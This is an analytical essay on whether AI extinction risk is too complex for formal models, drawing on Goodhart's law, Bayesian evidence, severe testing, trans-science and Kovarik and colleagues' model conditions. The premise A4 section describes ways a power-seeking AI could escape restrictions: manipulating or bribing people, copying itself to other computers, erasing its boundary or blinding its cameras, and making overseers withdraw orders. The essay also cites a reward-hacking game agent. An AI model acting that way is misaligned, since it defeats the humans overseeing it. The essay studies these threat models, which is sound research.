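# Whether AI extinction risk could be too complex for science to model, and how to tell an unmodelled risk from no risk

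## What it means for a risk to be unmodelled

An unmodelled risk is a possible danger whose mechanism is missing from the models used to look for it. The danger may be real or imaginary. Either way, it won't appear in the models' results, so anyone who has to act needs a way to judge how strongly its absence counts as evidence of safety. Physicists faced this problem in the 1940s, when some asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and earth scientists faced it later with the ozone layer and the ice sheets. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) raises the possibility that the dynamics behind an extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real. The tools for weighing such a claim come mostly from statistics and the philosophy of science.

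### Models and what they leave out

A formal model is a mathematical or computational description precise enough that people can derive conclusions from it. For example, a journey planner for a bus trip with one change uses a timetable, a walking speed and perhaps a range of delays to work out whether the passenger catches the second bus. Its state space, the set of all situations it can represent, consists of every combination of bus positions, passenger position and clock time. That set includes a late first bus, but it includes a closed bridge only if the programmer gave the bridge an open and a closed state. Without those states, more computing power won't help the planner account for a closure.

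The obvious fix is to add the bridge to the model, then the roadworks, the other passengers and the drivers' health, but each addition multiplies the number of possible states. Twenty bridges that can each be open or closed give 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, for each arrangement of buses. With enough additions, the model stops being tractable, meaning that experts can no longer derive its consequences rigorously or compute them. Kovarik and colleagues class some variants of poker as tractable and a simulation of the real world under Newtonian physics as intractable.

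A model is informative about an argument if its results bear on whether the argument is sound. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a rocket that Alice points at the Moon, expecting it to land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A crude model with a moving Moon of roughly the right size can bear on Bob's objection even if the rest of its physics is wrong, but a model with a stationary Moon can't, however accurately the engine is modelled.

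The AI argument they want to test starts from a badly specified goal. Designers tell an AI system what to pursue through code, data or feedback, but what they specify is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people actually value. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write the true goal as a function G of a system's states and the proxy as a function M, and let a regulator keep only the states where M exceeds some threshold. In their simplest case, M equals G plus random noise, so choosing high values of M selects for high noise as well as high G. If G and the noise vary independently and by equal amounts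 around an average of zero, a state that scores 10 on the proxy has an expected true value of only 5.

That case is mild, since the true value still rises with the proxy. The problem is worse when selection pushes the system into states unlike those where the link between M and G was observed, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. The link can also break when the regulator's own intervention changes the causes at work, or when other agents exploit the proxy for their own goals. A small software example is the boat-racing game Coast Runners, in which an AI player rewarded for points went round in circles instead of finishing the race. The extremal variant matters most for unmodelled risks, because the states in which a proxy fails may be the ones nobody thought to include in the model.

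### Three kinds of silence

Suppose that no model shows a given danger. Call this silence, and mean no more by the word than that.

People tend to say that no model shows a bad outcome in three different situations. In the first, a model could have shown the danger but did not. For example, someone runs a trip planner that accounts for late buses through thousands of delayed mornings, and the passenger makes the connection every time. In the second, the model could not represent the danger, as when a planner that can't account for bridge closures reports a smooth trip while the bridge is closed. In the third, nobody built a model at all, and the passenger walked to the stop without using a planner.

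These distinctions are less clear in practice. A model may include the dangerous state but be so large that nobody ever computes a path to it, which makes it little better for detecting the danger than a model that omits the state. It also matters why a model is missing. Specialists may have briefly considered the idea and found a solid reason to drop it, tried to model it and given up because the mathematics was intractable, or failed to get funding. A solid reason for dropping the idea is evidence against the danger and should be examined. Intractable mathematics and lack of funding are almost no evidence either way.

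### What silence does to a probability

When models show no sign of a risk, how much one should lower one's estimate of it depends on how often they would show signs of it if it were real and how often they would do so if it were not.

If 100 of 1,000 proposed dangers are real, each has a 10% prior probability of being real. Good models might flag 80% of the real dangers and 5% of the imaginary ones. They would leave 875 dangers unflagged, 20 of them real, so the probability that an unflagged danger is real would be about 2.3%. If the models instead flagged only 6% of the real dangers, with the same false-alarm rate, they would leave 949 unflagged, 94 of them real. The probability that an unflagged danger is real would then be about 9.9%, almost the same as the prior.

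In symbols, with prior p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f:

P(real, given silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The same rule is easier to use in odds. The odds after silence equal the odds before it multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − f). This multiplier is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For an alarm, the ratio is d/f. The table keeps the prior at 10% and the false-alarm rate at 5%.

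| Chance that the models reveal a real risk | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of the risk after silence | Probability of the risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.21 | 2.3% | 64% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 8.6% | 31% |
| 6% | 0.99 | 9.9% | 12% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 10% | 10% |

The last column should worry anyone who wants to use a simple model to prove that a danger is real. When detection and false alarms are about equally common, both ratios are close to 1, and a positive result is as uninformative as a negative one. Kovarik and colleagues give an extreme example, in which the agent has two actions labelled "help" and "harm". If the modeller also gives "harm" the higher reward, the agent will choose it, and nobody learns anything about the world.

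A low prior makes positive results even less reliable. With the good models of the top row, an alarm is more likely false than true once the prior drops below about 6%, and at a prior of 1% an alarm raises the probability to only 14%. *The Certainty Bound* (2026), a preprint on the limits of scientific reliability, uses this relation to derive a general threshold for accepting a positive finding, based on how well the test discriminates relative to the prior. When most of the hypotheses tested are false, even statistically significant results from a reasonably powerful test can be wrong more often than right.

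However, an alarm can be strong evidence even when it comes from a method that seldom detects anything. If the detection rate stays at 6% but the false alarm rate is only one in a thousand, silence lowers the 10% prior only to 9.5%, while an alarm raises it to 87%.

### Absence of evidence

If finding something would raise the probability of a hypothesis, then looking and failing to find it must lower that probability, because the prior is a weighted average of the probabilities after each result. This is in tension with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober examines the slogan in a 2009 paper, *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, using the likelihood ratio to measure the strength of evidence. His central example is what it means if nobody has found a fossil of an intermediate form between two species.

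Suppose intermediates certainly existed if two species share an ancestor, and existed with probability q if they don't. Let a be the chance that palaeontologists would have found one by now if any existed. Finding one multiplies the odds of common ancestry by a/(aq), which is 1/q, and not finding one multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − aq). If q is 10% and a is 1%, these factors are 10 and about 0.99. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore strictly false here, but the error is too small to matter. It is exactly true when a is zero, as when nobody has looked. Likewise, the lack of a model is no evidence against a danger that nobody has modelled, unless the reasons for not modelling it carry information about the danger.

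Sober also discusses a fishing example that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. A net with a wide mesh will catch no small fish whether or not the lake contains any, so their absence from the catch is no evidence about whether they are in the lake. Similarly, a model whose state space leaves out the dangerous mechanism cannot show harm from that mechanism, so the absence of such harm in its results is no evidence about the risk, however many times the model is run.

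Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, doubts that probabilities explain how scientists reason from missing evidence. On what Brewer calls the Probabilistic View, absence of evidence counts when finding evidence was highly expected. Yet researchers in the palaeosciences rarely expect to find evidence, and they argue from its absence anyway. Brewer defends such arguments on pragmatic grounds, because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the surrounding assumptions on which the main one depends. This is a fair description of good practice, and an empty result from a model should prompt people to check the model's assumptions. It is less of an objection to the likelihood ratio, which doesn't require a find to be highly expected, only more probable under one hypothesis than under the other, and a small difference yields a small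 amount of evidence.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo sets out a severity requirement for evidence in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). In its weak form, data are no evidence for a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim and had little or no capacity to find its flaws. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". In its strong form, a claim that passes a test highly capable of exposing its flaws has evidence in its favour. The claim "this danger does not exist" therefore passes a severe test only if the models' detection rate is high, meaning that they would probably have shown the danger had it existed.

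Mayo separates this from how probable a claim is. Physicists thought the Higgs particle was probable, even necessary, long before they tested its existence well, around 2012. In the worked example, the absence of danger is also probable but poorly tested. Its probability is 90.1% after the poor models show no danger, but it was already 90% before anyone ran them. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior, so it is a mistake to cite the models as the reason for it.

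She illustrates a good test with an everyday example. Before a trip to Britain, she weighs herself on three scales, and all three show an extra three pounds when she holds three copies of a one-pound book. When she returns, every scale shows a gain of four pounds or more, while the books still weigh the same. It would be a preposterous coincidence if all three scales weighed the books correctly but were wrong about her. The argument depends on the scales being separate instruments and on her having checked each one against a known weight.

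Agreement without those features can mislead badly. Observational studies repeatedly suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women after the menopause against heart disease. The women who took it were also healthier, better educated and less often obese than those who did not, and the studies had little ability to expose that bias. When researchers ran a large randomised trial, they found an increased risk of heart disease. Agreement among models that show no risk can mislead in the same way. Two good models whose omissions are independent would lower the 10% prior to about 0.5%. If the second model has the same omissions as the first, the figure stays at 2.3%, and adding more models with those omissions would not lower it.

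Positive results can fail the requirement just as easily. Mayo's favourite example of a bad test is the Texan who fires at a barn and then paints targets around the bullet holes. A modeller does much the same by adjusting the assumptions until catastrophe appears and publishing only that version.

Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that a likelihood ratio does not guarantee a severe test. In Mayo's example, observing a white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the likelihood ratio favouring the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white is infinite. But the observation does not rule out that 30% or 60% of swans are white. The ratio compares only two of many hypotheses, so the one it favours can still be very poorly tested.

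Her warning applies directly to "the risk is real", which is rarely a single hypothesis. The 10% prior could be split evenly between two mechanisms. The models can represent the first and flag it 80% of the time. The second lies outside their state space, so they flag it only by accident, 5% of the time. If the models flag nothing, the probability of the first mechanism falls from 5% to about 1.1%, while that of the second rises slightly to 5.2%. The total falls to 6.3%, but more than four fifths of it now comes from the mechanism the models cannot represent, which a single detection rate for "the risk" would have hidden.

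Severity has a serious problem too. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) points out that Mayo's account needs the probability of the data if the hypothesis is false, but that she gives no general way to construct it. For a vague alternative such as "some danger exists that we have left out", there is no apparent way to construct it. The Bayesian version has the same gap, since somebody must still supply the 80% or the 6%. A modeller can test whether the method finds dangers that are already known, which is the equivalent of putting the books on the scales. This gives a detection rate for dangers that resemble the known ones, but whether an unmodelled danger resembles them remains a judgement.

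### Questions that science can pose and not answer

Some tests are easy to describe but impossible to carry out. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg calls the questions such tests would answer trans-scientific. They are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

His best-known example concerns the genetic effect of weak radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the spontaneous mutation rate in mice. If the response is linear, 150 millirem, a two-hundredth of that dose, raises the rate by half a per cent. This estimate mattered because radiation standards bodies had accepted a yearly dose of about 150 millirem for part of the population. Weinberg calculated that confirming the increase by direct experiment would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence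 level, and 195 million at 60%.

The figure is so large because the number of animals needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so halving the effect requires four times as many mice. Weinberg's own footnote fits this rule, since raising the dose about thirtyfold, to the amount a woman might receive over her child-bearing years, cuts the number needed by a factor near 900, to around 10 million. At the original dose, even an impractically large colony of eight million would detect the effect only about 6% of the time, by the usual statistical approximation with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A negative result from it would be worth as little as one from the poor model in the worked example. Weinberg adds that no finite experiment can prove an environmental factor totally harmless.

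Weinberg sees a related problem in estimates of catastrophic reactor accidents. Engineers calculated the probability by drawing accident trees, in which each branch begins with the failure of a component of known reliability, and arrived at figures like one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking that figure directly would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to expect a single accident. Weinberg also objects that the tree, which is a formal model, may have an incomplete state space. There is no proof that the engineers have identified every way the reactor could fail, and the estimate leaves out any failure they missed, however likely it is.

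Weinberg uses the term "trans-science" more broadly than is helpful. He also applies it to the behaviour of individual people, which he thinks varies too much to predict precisely, and to choices between research priorities, which depend on values. A letter in reply, published in *Minerva* under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, called for a further distinction between questions that science is inherently unable to answer and those it cannot yet answer. This distinction matters for any claim that science cannot detect a risk, because better mathematics or cheaper computing can make the second kind of question answerable.

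Low-dose radiation shows how long such a question can stay open. Weinberg knew of indirect experiments suggesting that the response at low doses was quadratic instead of linear, but he did not consider them definitive. *The New Radiobiology* (Ulsh, 2012) describes two expert reviews of the low-dose evidence from 2005. The US National Research Council found the evidence consistent with a linear response with no safe threshold, while the French academies of science and medicine concluded the opposite.

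According to Weinberg, a scientist's first duty in such disputes is to make clear where science ends. He thought neither side in the radiation dispute of his day had been willing to do so. He also described how engineers could work around the unanswered question. By 1972 they could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed, and regulators were lowering the standards to match. Nobody had settled the shape of the dose-response curve, but the doses in dispute had moved much closer to zero, where all the experts agreed there was no danger.

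## The argument that AI extinction risk may be too complex to model

Nobody can directly test whether AI would cause human extinction, so the question resembles Weinberg's trans-scientific ones in some ways. Kovarik and colleagues ask which formal models could inform the dispute over whether the danger is real, and take no position on it themselves. They consider only accidents, in which developers unintentionally build or deploy a powerful AI agent whose goals differ from what they intended. They exclude deliberate misuse and slower failures of whole societies, such as a world that grows too chaotic for anyone to steer, though they expect the slower failures to be similarly hard to demonstrate formally.

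### How an argument determines what a model needs

Alice's Moon rocket can't steer after launch. Bob's objection to it has three steps. The rocket points at where the Moon is now, the Moon will move away, and the rocket is too slow to arrive before it does. To check the first step, a model has to represent the directions of the rocket and the Moon. For the second, it has to represent the Moon's motion, and for the third, the rocket's flight time.

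A crude calculation with these ingredients settles Bob's point. The Moon is about 384,000 km away and moves at about 1 km per second, so it travels about 260,000 km during a three-day flight. To hit the Moon, a rocket aimed at its current centre would have to arrive within about 29 minutes, before the Moon had moved by its own radius of 1,737 km. The rocket would need to travel at about 220 km per second, roughly twenty times the speed at which the Apollo spacecraft left Earth orbit.

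The calculation ignores gravity and treats the Moon's path as a straight line, but neither error matters here. It also uses the Moon's radius, which Bob's three steps don't mention. A model that includes the Moon's motion but not its size meets all three conditions and still can't show whether the rocket hits. The conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient, and a model that meets them may still be useless.

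In *Which Model Properties are Necessary for Evaluating an Argument?*, Kovarik and Mattsson (2024) explain why Alice and Bob, the people in their example, examine one argument that a rocket will miss, rather than the claim itself. The rocket might explode or hit a satellite, which neither of them can predict. A single simple argument is easier to check, but if it fails, the rocket may still miss for some other reason.

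They add two caveats that matter a good deal for AI. First, the method covers only what they call straightforward evaluation, which means building a model of the dynamics in the argument, putting in the data and checking the result. Someone who finds an indirect way to show that the conclusion is false doesn't need a model with these properties. Second, the list of properties depends on how Bob words his argument. If he says only that the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, the model needs only a Moon that can move.

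### The weak law and its stronger relatives

Kovarik and colleagues apply this procedure to the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction. "Virtually" allows for exceptions such as an instruction to shut down immediately, which gives an agent nothing further to optimise, or a goal that captured human values perfectly, which would be safe to pursue without limit.

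This version of the law is weak because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. Kovarik and colleagues assume agents capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, and leave open whether anyone could build one. They also define the law loosely on purpose, so nobody could prove or refute it as it stands.

The order of the quantifiers matters here, as *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, a companion post to the paper, explains. With G for a goal and O for an amount of optimisation power, the post contrasts two claims:

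- Weak version: for every G (exceptions aside) there is some O such that pursuing G with power O leads to extinction.
- Uniform version: there is some O such that, for every G (exceptions aside), pursuing G with power O leads to extinction.

Suppose there are only three goals, and they become deadly at power levels of 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000. The weak version is true, since each goal has a deadly level. If extra power never makes a goal safe again, the uniform version is also true, because all three goals are deadly at 1,000,000. But if there are infinitely many goals and their thresholds rise without limit, the weak version is still true and the uniform version is false, because no single level is high enough to make every goal deadly.

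Neither version puts a number on any threshold, so neither helps someone decide whether to build a particular system. That decision would need a quantitative version, which relates the quality of the goal and the power behind it to how good or bad the outcome is. It would distinguish three points: where further optimisation starts to make things worse, where the outcome becomes worse than with no optimisation at all, and where extinction occurs. Designers would have time to see things going wrong and correct the goal if these points lie far apart, but they may get no warning if the points lie close together.

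The weak law could therefore be true in a world where AI never kills anyone. Dangerous amounts of power might be unreachable, people might choose goals that don't lead to unlimited optimisation, or they might correct goals often enough to avoid harm. A sceptic about AI risk can accept the weak law without contradiction, and proving it would leave most of the practical dispute unresolved.

### From a bad goal to extinction

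The argument for the weak law has four premises. Kovarik and colleagues present it as representative of existing arguments. They don't claim that it is new or the best available, and they don't defend its premises.

Premise A1 is that attempts to specify human values fully will be imperfect. Concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to capture formally because they rest on abstractions that are hard to ground in fundamental physics. An AI trained to maximise the number of smiling humans might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans, because those satisfy its specification better than real humans do.

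According to A2, an agent with a misspecified goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings unless something constrains it, because it could modify or dismantle almost anything for resources. The tiny pictures are harmless in themselves, but making enough of them could require taking apart much of the Earth.

A3 is the further claim that such disruption, taken to the extreme, would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and environment. People would also object to many changes they could survive, so an agent might find it efficient to remove them before they could interfere.

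Premise A4 deals with the obvious countermeasure of restricting what the agent can do, and holds that restrictions fail by default against a sufficiently powerful agent. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate it with a useful but power-seeking robot, whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. They consider four ways out:

- A4.1, acting through other agents. The robot promises a human control of the Earth in exchange for following its instructions, or gives advice on global warming that raises international tension until people come to rely on it and release it.
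- A4.2, acting through tools or copies. It builds a helper robot, to which the order doesn't apply, or uploads its code to a nearby computer.
- A4.3, attacking the restriction itself. It rubs out the chalk or damages its own cameras so that it can't see the circle.
- A4.4, doing something nobody foresaw. It discovers an unknown way of manipulating people and makes its overseer withdraw the order.

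In logical form, the argument is A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ (A4.1 ∨ A4.2 ∨ A4.3 ∨ A4.4), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A1, A2 and A3 must all hold, along with at least one of the four escape routes, A4.1 to A4.4.

A1 is easy to grant, because hardly anyone thinks a goal specification can be perfect. But A2 and A3 require the kind of error that makes an agent willing to sacrifice people for resources, and a specification could contain many errors without containing that one. A good model would have to examine how an imperfect specification differs from a lethally imperfect one.

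Designers might also keep correcting the goal instead of setting it once, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's judgements of a system's behaviour steer its training. Kovarik and colleagues answer that such a process can itself be a target for optimisation, because using it continuously amounts to maximising long-term human approval. This shows that correction isn't automatically safe, but concluding that a system trained on approval would come to pursue long-term approval at any cost requires a further claim about how training works.

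### What a model of the argument would need

Kovarik and colleagues turn the reason for each premise into a condition that states what a model must have for that reason to apply in it. These are conditions NC1 to NC4. Two more, NC0 and FS, apply to any environment meant for theoretical analysis, whatever the argument. For each condition, the table gives one example that meets it and one that doesn't.

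| Condition | What it requires | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC0 | People built or chose the model mainly to be a reasonably accurate picture of what they are studying | The mathematical game of chess, as a model of the board game | The same game, as a metaphor for a medieval war |
| NC1 | Things people care about, such as "human" or "harm", are not basic elements of the environment | The task of classifying photographs made of pixels | A perfect simulation of the world whose people care about a single variable |
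| NC2 | An agent can modify or dismantle virtually anything | An Earth built in the game Minecraft | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue full of inert parts |
| NC3 | Some outcomes represent human extinction | An Earth built in the shooting game Doom, with every human controlling a character | Coast Runners, where at most a boat crashes |
| NC4.1 | Other agents or powerful optimisation processes react flexibly | The negotiation game Diplomacy against smart humans | The Sims, whose characters are too inflexible |
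| NC4.2 | The agent can copy itself | Core War, in which programs fight for control of a virtual computer | Core War with a ban on copying |
| NC4.3 | Any constraints on the agent exist inside the environment | A program in Core War, whose code its rivals can overwrite | Thought experiments that place the agent's utility function outside the universe |
| NC4.4 | The environment has dynamics that the agent's designer didn't know about | Coast Runners, to a limited degree, because of its going-in-circles exploit | Simulations whose designers regard exploiting bugs as illegitimate |
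| FS | Experts can find near-optimal strategies and prove them near-optimal | Toy problems with a few states and known rules | The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human |

An informative model must satisfy NC0 to NC3 and at least one of the four parts of NC4. The conditions overlap, but none is redundant. For each of NC1 to NC4, Kovarik and colleagues describe an environment that fails it and satisfies the other three, though they admit that some of these environments are contrived. The Doom example fails only NC2, because the game's scenery can't be taken apart.

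NC0 concerns how people arrived at a model, not whether the model is right. For example, a model could be a world exactly like ours except that building advanced AI is impossible. Nobody knows that it is impossible, so choosing this model would mean assuming the answer, and the model would fail NC0 even if the assumption later proved true.

FS also differs from the rest in that failing it rules out only rigorous theoretical results. The model can still be used for experiments.

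The real world meets every condition except FS, as would a perfect simulation of it. The toy problems that meet FS leave out most of what the argument relies on. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that there may be no usable model between these extremes, because each condition seems to make a model harder to analyse. Experiments might help where models fail, but they could involve building ever more powerful AI. Existing scientific methods could then be unable to detect the risk of extinction from AI.

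### Defining extinction where there are no people

Kovarik also works out what it would mean for the law to be true in a formal environment. Such an environment contains no people who could die. A modeller could label certain states "extinction", but could then get any result by choosing which states to label.

Kovarik's alternative is an interpretation, a function φ that maps each state ω of the abstract environment Ω to a state φ(ω) of the real world. An abstract state is extinction-level if it maps to a state of the world in which every person on Earth is dead. Kovarik calls the definition semi-formal because nobody can write down the set of all real-world states. In practice, a modeller describes φ in words and adds detail when it starts to matter.

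A goal specification g then ranks the states. It "incentivises extinction-level Goodharting" if there is a threshold beyond which every outcome is extinction-level:

∃ω₀ ∀ω: if g ranks ω at least as high as ω₀, then ω is an extinction-level state under φ.

The weak law becomes the claim that the set of such goals is large. What should count as large is an open question. Kovarik tentatively guesses that the set includes every non-trivial goal humanity could specify if the whole Earth made doing so its main priority for five years.

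One of his examples is a grid where one square is a big red button, and an agent that steps on the button causes extinction. With finitely many states, a goal meets the definition exactly when all of its top-ranked states are extinction-level. If the grid has 100 squares and a goal ranks them all without ties, only one square is top-ranked, and that square is the button in one of every 100 possible rankings. The designer can avoid those rankings by penalising the button, so the law fails on this grid.

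Kovarik expects the same to happen in nearly every model built to study AI risk. To show a catastrophe formally, the modeller must describe the catastrophic states, and a designer can use that description to give the agent a huge penalty for reaching any of them.

The law holds in some models, but he finds them useless. In one, a randomly chosen infinite sequence of the digits 0 to 9 represents utopia, and every other such sequence represents extinction. Specifying the one good sequence would take infinite effort, so virtually every goal that people could write down ends in disaster. We can learn nothing about the real world from this model, because nobody chose its interpretation for accuracy. The law might also hold in a computer program that simulated something like our world, but nobody could write down or analyse such a program.

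In *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, the series of posts that accompanies the paper, Kovarik conjectures that the law is false in any environment simple enough for formal analysis. The conjecture covers only environments that are at least somewhat accurate, because otherwise one could interpret every state as the Earth exploding.

Even a confined game can quickly become unmanageable to analyse. A superintelligent Go player that could only place stones might still spell out messages on the board and manipulate its opponent. A single position doesn't record the whole conversation, so the modeller has to use entire game histories as the states. A Go board has 361 points that can each be empty, black or white, which gives up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷², and there are far more possible histories than arrangements.

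The conjecture has two weaknesses. First, Kovarik admits that he can't define "somewhat accurate", so if someone produced a simple model in which the law held, a defender could always reply that the model wasn't accurate enough. Second, the penalty argument works only if the designer inside the model knows everything the modeller knows, which isn't true of all formal models. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case, the regulator sees only the proxy M, not the true goal G. A modeller could hide the catastrophic states from the designer in the same way, and Kovarik suggests having a less knowledgeable person design the agent. It would be hard to justify how much to hide, though, since a modeller who hides enough can guarantee a disaster.

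### Whether literal extinction is the right target

When Kovarik and colleagues announced the paper online, a reader objected to its strict definition of extinction, "Literally every person on Earth is dead." The commenter thought literal extinction was an odd outcome to study because it depends heavily on questions that are hard to reason about, such as how likely aliens would be to trade substantial resources for emulated human minds. The prospect of such a trade would give even an indifferent AI a reason to preserve people.

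Kovarik agreed that this was fair but said the ideas aren't sensitive to the choice of outcome. The point was more to find out what properties a model must have before anyone can evaluate the arguments rigorously than to decide whether they succeed. When he asked for an alternative, the commenter suggested a catastrophe with a more than 50% chance that AI kills over a billion people. Kovarik didn't want that wording because humanity might suffer such a disaster and still control its future. He also rejected "existential risk", since it covers futures in which humanity survives but does net harm. Another suggestion in the thread was "full loss-of-control to AIs".

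His reply holds for most of the conditions. If the feared outcome becomes loss of control, NC3 changes, because the model must represent people who are alive but powerless. NC1, NC2 and NC4 do not change, and much of the supposed complexity comes from them.

A second commenter argued that the literal wording requires one more condition. If an AI indifferent to people might still keep them alive because a neighbouring AI would pay it to, a model has to represent that incentive before it can test A2 or A3. The commenter preferred to redefine extinction as an outcome in which an indifferent AI fully decides the fate of every living human. Under the literal wording, the objection strengthens the case that a suitable model would be complicated.

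### How much a missing proof counts

According to *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, many sceptics doubt AI risk because nobody has described the threat rigorously. They reason that if the danger were real, someone should be able to prove it in a mathematical model. Kovarik has some sympathy with this as a general rule but thinks it fails here. If every model simple enough to analyse is too simple for the law to hold, no proof would appear whether or not the law holds in the real world. The missing proof would therefore be almost no evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

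That conclusion depends on the conjecture being right. Suppose someone thinks the conjecture has a 50% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, researchers would by now have had a 60% chance of proving a real danger. If the danger is real, the chance of a proof by now is 30%. If nobody proves dangers that don't exist, the lack of a proof lowers a 10% prior probability of danger to about 7.2%. So someone who is unsure about the conjecture should still count the lack of a proof as weak evidence of safety.

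None of this raises the probability of extinction, and people who warn of it can't use a toy model as proof either.

Kovarik also draws a stronger conclusion, that the fields that build AI are fundamentally unqualified to judge its risks because computer science and AI intentionally favour simple models. This goes too far, since much of the work in these fields consists of experiments on real systems, which needn't miss the same risks that formal models miss. Kovarik himself mentions that cautious extrapolation from well-chosen experiments might still reveal the danger.

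### From added complexity to no tractable model

Kovarik and colleagues state the crucial step cautiously, saying that each condition "seems to" add complexity, so a model that meets them all may need to be highly complex. In an overview of the series, Kovarik likewise claims only that the conditions seem to set a lower bound on a model's complexity. Nobody has proved such a bound, and a proof would first need a measure of complexity, which the paper doesn't give.

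Some of the support comes from Kovarik's own attempts at modelling. He wanted a simple model in which he could prove that a proposed safety method would work. In the models he could analyse, ordinary RLHF worked just as well, so they didn't contain the problem the method was supposed to solve. When he imagined models rich enough to contain the problem, he could no longer do the mathematics. He did find simple models in which the method worked and RLHF failed, but they weren't realistic. He says his search for good models wasn't exhaustive.

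A model's tractability depends on whether it has structure that a proof can exploit, and a list of conditions doesn't show whether it does. Even a very large model can be tractable. In 2015 researchers essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with about 3 × 10¹⁷ game states. The Game of Life is intractable in general, though its rules are short. A live cell on a grid survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Patterns on the grid can carry out any computation, and no general method can predict what an arbitrary pattern will eventually do.

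FS may also be stricter than needed to evaluate the argument. It requires near-optimal strategies for every goal of interest. But a modeller testing A3 would learn a lot from a proof that every strategy above a certain score destroys something people need, even without finding the best strategy. Similarly, chess players can show that a king and queen beat a lone king, although nobody has solved chess. Models that fail FS could still produce partial results that inform the debate.

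Coarse models also work well for many complicated systems. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity without tracking individual molecules, because their motions average out. There is good reason to doubt that AI risk is like this, because a powerful optimiser doesn't sample the details of the world at random. It may search for the rare arrangement that a coarse description leaves out, which is the subject of A4.4. But some coarse limits hold however clever the agent is. For example, no strategy can create energy from nothing. The list of conditions doesn't cover whether such limits are tight enough to bear on extinction.

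The conclusion may also depend on how the argument is worded. Whenever Kovarik and Mattsson claim that a useful model must have certain properties, they add that it might be better to modify the argument first. Kovarik and colleagues believe their conditions would also apply to a range of other arguments for extinction, but they don't work through any of them.

They also allow that the problem may decompose into independent parts, each simple enough to study separately. If each of the four premises needed a model with 1,000 states, a joint model could need up to 1,000⁴ states, or a trillion, while four separate models would need 4,000 in total. Some of the parts already have a formal literature. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), for instance, formalises Goodhart's law without assuming independence or tying it to one learning paradigm. Work like this can make A1 more precise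 without having to model a world that an agent can dismantle.

Models of separate parts of the extinction argument are hard to combine. One model might show that designers usually get goals slightly wrong, and another that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to seize resources. These results combine into an argument for extinction risk only if agents with slightly wrong human goals behave like agents with random ones, and neither model tests that. Someone would have to study that connection directly, perhaps in a model that includes both designers who make mistakes and resources worth seizing.

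In a comment on Kovarik and Mattsson's post, Nathan Helm-Burger suggests a way to keep track of such connections. Discussions of the future could list which model applies if assumptions A and B both hold, if only one does, and if neither does. Some combinations would be marked as having no model yet, and people could then start to build one. Helm-Burger complains that people who have a model for one combination tend to insist that this combination is the most likely and keep refining its details.

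## Formal models of misaligned AI that can be solved

Researchers have proved theorems in which an agent with a slightly wrong goal produces a terrible outcome. If these theorems apply to real AI systems, formal methods can model at least part of the danger. Whether they apply depends on their assumptions, and working through the models with numbers is the easiest way to see how those assumptions affect the results.

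### Leaving something out of the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when an incomplete goal does harm. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers called attributes, one for each thing a person cares about. Each attribute has a lower bound. The person's true utility rises with every attribute, but raising any attribute uses limited resources, so only some states are feasible. The person can change the world only through a robot, whose proxy utility function depends on only some of the L attributes. The robot moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

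If the robot's path settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does count. The proxy would rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and the other two at 6, for a total of 18. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, and no attribute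 can fall below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

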